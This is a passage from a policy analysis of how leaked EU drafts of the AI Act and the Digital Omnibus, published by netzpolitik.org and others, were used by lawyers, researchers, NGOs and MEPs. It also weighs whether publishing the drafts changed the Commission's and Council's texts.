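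The site's coverage of the 2026 negotiations seems to have relied more on public material. Glismann and Köver's article on the May deal links to the Council's press release. The summaries in *Digitaler Omnibus* for May to November 2026 don't mention publishing any leaked document in full, although an article may include a document that its summary leaves out. A text by the Irish Council presidency on AI training leaked in September, and noyb's *EU-Mitgliedstaaten planen „digitale Enteignung“ der Europäer im Interesse von KI-Unternehmen* discusses it, but the text belongs to the data bill and there is no sign that netzpolitik.org released it.

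## Who used the documents, and did publishing them change anything?

A Swiss legal site, a German business school, parliamentary researchers and a privacy group used documents from netzpolitik.org and named it as their source. Others probably used them without crediting the site.

### Lawyers, academics and the Bundestag

datenrecht.ch summarised both omnibus drafts before the Commission had presented them and pointed readers to netzpolitik.org for the documents. It called the changes surprisingly far-reaching. Law firms such as CMS also briefed clients, without crediting a source.

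Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026) links to netzpolitik.org's PDF of the German government's paper on the GDPR and lists Germany's wishes alongside the Commission's official proposals. The *Anhang* gives 23 October 2025 as the release date, but that may be the date of the German paper itself. netzpolitik.org stored the PDF in a November folder, and noyb, a data protection group in Vienna, wrote shortly before 11 November that the paper had leaked the previous week.

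The annex also lends partial support to noyb's claim that many changes in the leaked draft looked like "a 1:1 copy" of German demands. Germany and the Commission both wanted to curb abusive requests by people for their own data. But Germany asked for easier use of sensitive data only in emergencies such as a pandemic, while the Commission proposed an exception that would let AI companies train on it. The Commission also ignored German suggestions on certification and on protecting consumers and young people.

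The Bundestag's researchers cited a different netzpolitik.org leak. Their paper *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026) answers a member's question about police plans to match photos of faces against images on the open internet. The AI Act bans using AI to build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. The interior ministry had written two bills on this kind of photo matching, dated 26 June 2025, and netzpolitik.org published them on 23 July. A footnote in the paper cites that publication. The ministries were still negotiating the bills when the researchers finished in January 2026.

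Experts whom the parliamentary researchers consulted agreed that such a search is not currently feasible without stored data, which could amount to a banned database. The leak let the researchers test a plan against the AI Act before the government had agreed on a bill. They evidently considered the site's copies reliable enough to cite, although the bills were German police law, not AI Act documents.

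### The campaign before 19 November 2025

noyb made the most detailed documented use of the omnibus drafts. Its first reaction linked to the "Original Text Leak (via Netzpolitik.org)" and offered a table of the proposed changes with comments. The group noticed, for example, that the data draft favoured the "operation" of AI systems as well as their training, without defining the word. A company using an ordinary database would still have had to find a legal basis for processing personal data. The same processing by an AI system could have counted as a legitimate interest. noyb needed the exact wording to make this objection. Its analysis concerned the data bill, however, and not the amendments to the AI Act.

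On 11 November, noyb, EDRi and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wrote to the responsible commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath. According to noyb's *Open letter* (2025), they complained that the Commission had neither announced such deep changes nor assessed their impact. noyb's announcement refers only to "the leaked draft", but noyb had just linked to netzpolitik.org's version, so the letter probably relied on it at least in part.

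A larger coalition followed with a letter on 13 November, signed by 127 organisations by most counts and 128 in the German version. People vs Big Tech's *“Stop the Digital Omnibus,” Say 127 Civil Society Organisations* (2025) attributes the alarm to "leaked documents". The German text, published by Digitale Gesellschaft, more cautiously describes what the Commission "reportedly" plans. Its only link to netzpolitik.org is to an investigation into the trade in location data. The letter warned that AI providers could secretly exempt themselves from their obligations, although they could already exempt themselves and only the secrecy would have been new.

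Amnesty International (2025) published a joint statement by German groups the same day. They too mention leaked plans without identifying a copy, and they blame the German government for pushing for some of the changes. Their claim that almost all other governments wanted only small changes matches a leaked summary of governments' positions that noyb had linked to.

Researchers also responded quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Briefing on the leaked EU Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) appeared on 13 November, and Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025) examined the draft's new definitions four days later. Both responded to the leak, but they may not have used netzpolitik.org's files.

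Members of the European Parliament also objected to the draft. Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan* describes a scathing letter from the Social Democrats, followed by protests from the Greens, the liberal group Renew Europe and members of The Left. MEPs could also have learned of the draft from Agence Europe, which had analysed a leaked version on 6 November. netzpolitik.org gave the public a free copy, but the opposition would probably have formed without it.

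### Other publishers of AI Act documents

netzpolitik.org was one of several publishers, and for the original Act it was not the most important. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, released a complete draft from the French Council presidency in June 2022. It did so the day before a Council working party was due to discuss the latest changes.

In January 2024, Euractiv's technology editor, Luca Bertuzzi, posted the near-final Act, citing "massive public attention". His four-column version showed how each institution's position compared with the result. According to IAPP, governments had received the text only the previous afternoon, and Bertuzzi reported that their officials would not have time to analyse all of it. Soon after his post, Laura Caroli, an adviser in the European Parliament, posted a shorter consolidated version that was easier to read as a law.

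Table.Media released a paper that revealed more about the Council's bargaining position. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 17 April, asked governments where they could give way before the trilogue on 28 April. Parliament wanted to move all the listed product laws, including those on medical devices, toys and machinery, to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply. The paper reports "no support in the Council" for this, yet one of its fallback options was to move some of the laws, such as the one on machinery. The deal in May included a special arrangement for machinery, a concession that someone who had the paper before the trilogue could have anticipated.

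noyb itself became a publisher in September 2026. Politico had leaked a draft by the Irish Council presidency on AI training data, and noyb posted free copies of that text and of Germany's comments, linking to Politico's paywalled article. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training*, reported on it for netzpolitik.org the same day and also credited Politico. Under this draft for the data bill, using personal data for AI would generally count as a legitimate interest. The Cypriot presidency had deleted this clause earlier in the year, and Ireland restored it.

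| Publisher | Document | Timing | Completeness and access | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statewatch | French presidency text, June 2022 | Day before a working party met | Full draft, free | Short introduction; quotes the presidency's list of changes |
| netzpolitik.org | Council text, December 2023 | After the political deal | Mainly the bans and related rules, free | Articles in German and English |
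| Luca Bertuzzi | Near-final Act, January 2024 | Eleven days before the planned approval by ambassadors | 892 pages in four columns, free | News reports |
| Laura Caroli | Near-final Act, January 2024 | Shortly after Bertuzzi | 258 pages of consolidated text, free | Not recorded |
| netzpolitik.org | Two omnibus drafts, November 2025 | At least a week before the proposal | Both working drafts, free | News coverage |
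| Table.Media | Revised Council mandate, April 2026 | Release date unclear | Council paper with four-column table, free | None in the PDF |
| noyb | Irish presidency text, September 2026 | A month before governments agreed their position | Draft and German comments, free | Detailed and strongly critical |

Of netzpolitik.org's two releases, the omnibus drafts had the better chance of making a difference, because the Commission could still change its proposal.

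### What changed after the omnibus leak

Several passages differed between the leaked drafts and the official texts of 19 November:

- **Sensitive data:** The data draft's limit to information that "directly" reveals a trait is missing from noyb's list of problems in the official text. Frankfurt School's annex also doesn't mention it among the changes to the relevant article.
- **Data on phones and computers:** noyb counted up to ten legal grounds in the draft for reading data from a person's device. Its first criticism of the official text on this point concerned only a list of permitted purposes, such as security.
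- **AI training:** The draft would have amended the GDPR's general article on legal grounds. The official text put the permission in a new Article 88c, according to Bleich, in *Commentary on far-reaching EU plans*, but its substance survived.
- **AI Act amendments:** The Commission cut the extra time for marking AI content, set a long delay for high-risk systems and removed the registration duty that the draft had only reduced.

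The changes on sensitive data, devices and marking suited the critics, but those on high-risk systems and registration went against them, so protest cannot explain the whole revision.

One source, noyb, wrote on 1 December that the Commission had removed some heavily criticised passages "in an effort to ease the opposition". This is plausible because the Commission needed Parliament's approval, and several groups there had just objected. But noyb had led the criticism and had an interest in seeing it succeed. On 19 November, noyb itself had stressed that the Commission was going ahead despite the protests. Even if its later account is right, noyb attributed the changes to the opposition after the leak, not to netzpolitik.org's copy in particular.

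The changes may also have come from the Commission's internal review. noyb reported that some departments had only five working days to comment on a draft of more than 180 pages. Their lawyers could have objected to the narrower protection for sensitive data without any outside pressure, because it conflicted with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. Distinguishing the effect of outside pressure from that of internal review would require the departments' comments and the dates on which the passages changed.

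Pressure from industry and governments better explains the changes that loosened the rules. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compares the proposals with technology companies' lobbying positions to show the companies' influence. Similarities between them suggest influence but do not prove that a company caused a particular clause. Bleich points to pressure from the United States and to the wishes of Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron. The two leaders' digital ministers had also backed the high-risk delay.

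The registration duty was later restored, but this is weak evidence that the leak had influence, even though the coalition had raised the issue in November. The leak gave critics only a short head start, because anyone could make the same objection once the Commission published its proposal, and the Commission accepted comments until 11 March 2026.

Publishing the Irish text did not stop a change that governments wanted. After its release, the Austrian Greens (2026) demanded that Austria vote no. Austria, Germany and Estonia did so on 21 October, but the Council still adopted its position and kept legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. No evidence links Austria's vote to the leak. Germany had supported looser rules for AI training, and its objections included the lack of an impact assessment.

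Duffy and Vranken (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, attribute the Council's turn to lobbying by technology companies and support from Germany and Ireland. They quote a March 2026 email in which a Meta lobbyist told a Danish official that he had heard the Cypriot presidency was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals. The lobbyist asked to discuss it. Large companies can evidently follow closed negotiations through their contacts, so they depend much less on published documents than the public does.

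### Can an early draft mislead readers?

A draft can mislead readers about what an institution will propose. Table.Media's report that the AI rules would not be postponed could have led a company to plan for the wrong deadline.

Summaries of a leak can add confusion. *EU weighs targeted delays to AI Act as draft outlines grace periods*, a page on the aggregator Particle News, described a one-year grace period for high-risk systems. CMS had reported such a period only for marking AI content. The two accounts may reflect different drafts, or the aggregator may have confused the provisions. With a published copy, readers can check what one version contains, but not which version the Commission will adopt.

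Careful readers recognised that the Commission's position was not yet final. Addleshaw Goddard (2025) told clients on 18 November that the Commission was still considering a delay, and noyb warned that the official position would become clear only on 19 November. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, also said that it had not yet decided whether to adjust the AI Act's timetable.

The case for early release is that objections are most useful before an institution commits itself. EDRi's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* argued that it was "not too late" to stop the plans. The benefit probably outweighed the risk here, because the official text corrected any mistaken impression within days. But the benefit is hard to measure. Critics attacked the limit on protection for sensitive data, and the Commission then dropped it. Their week of objections may have helped,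 or the Commission might have dropped the clause anyway.
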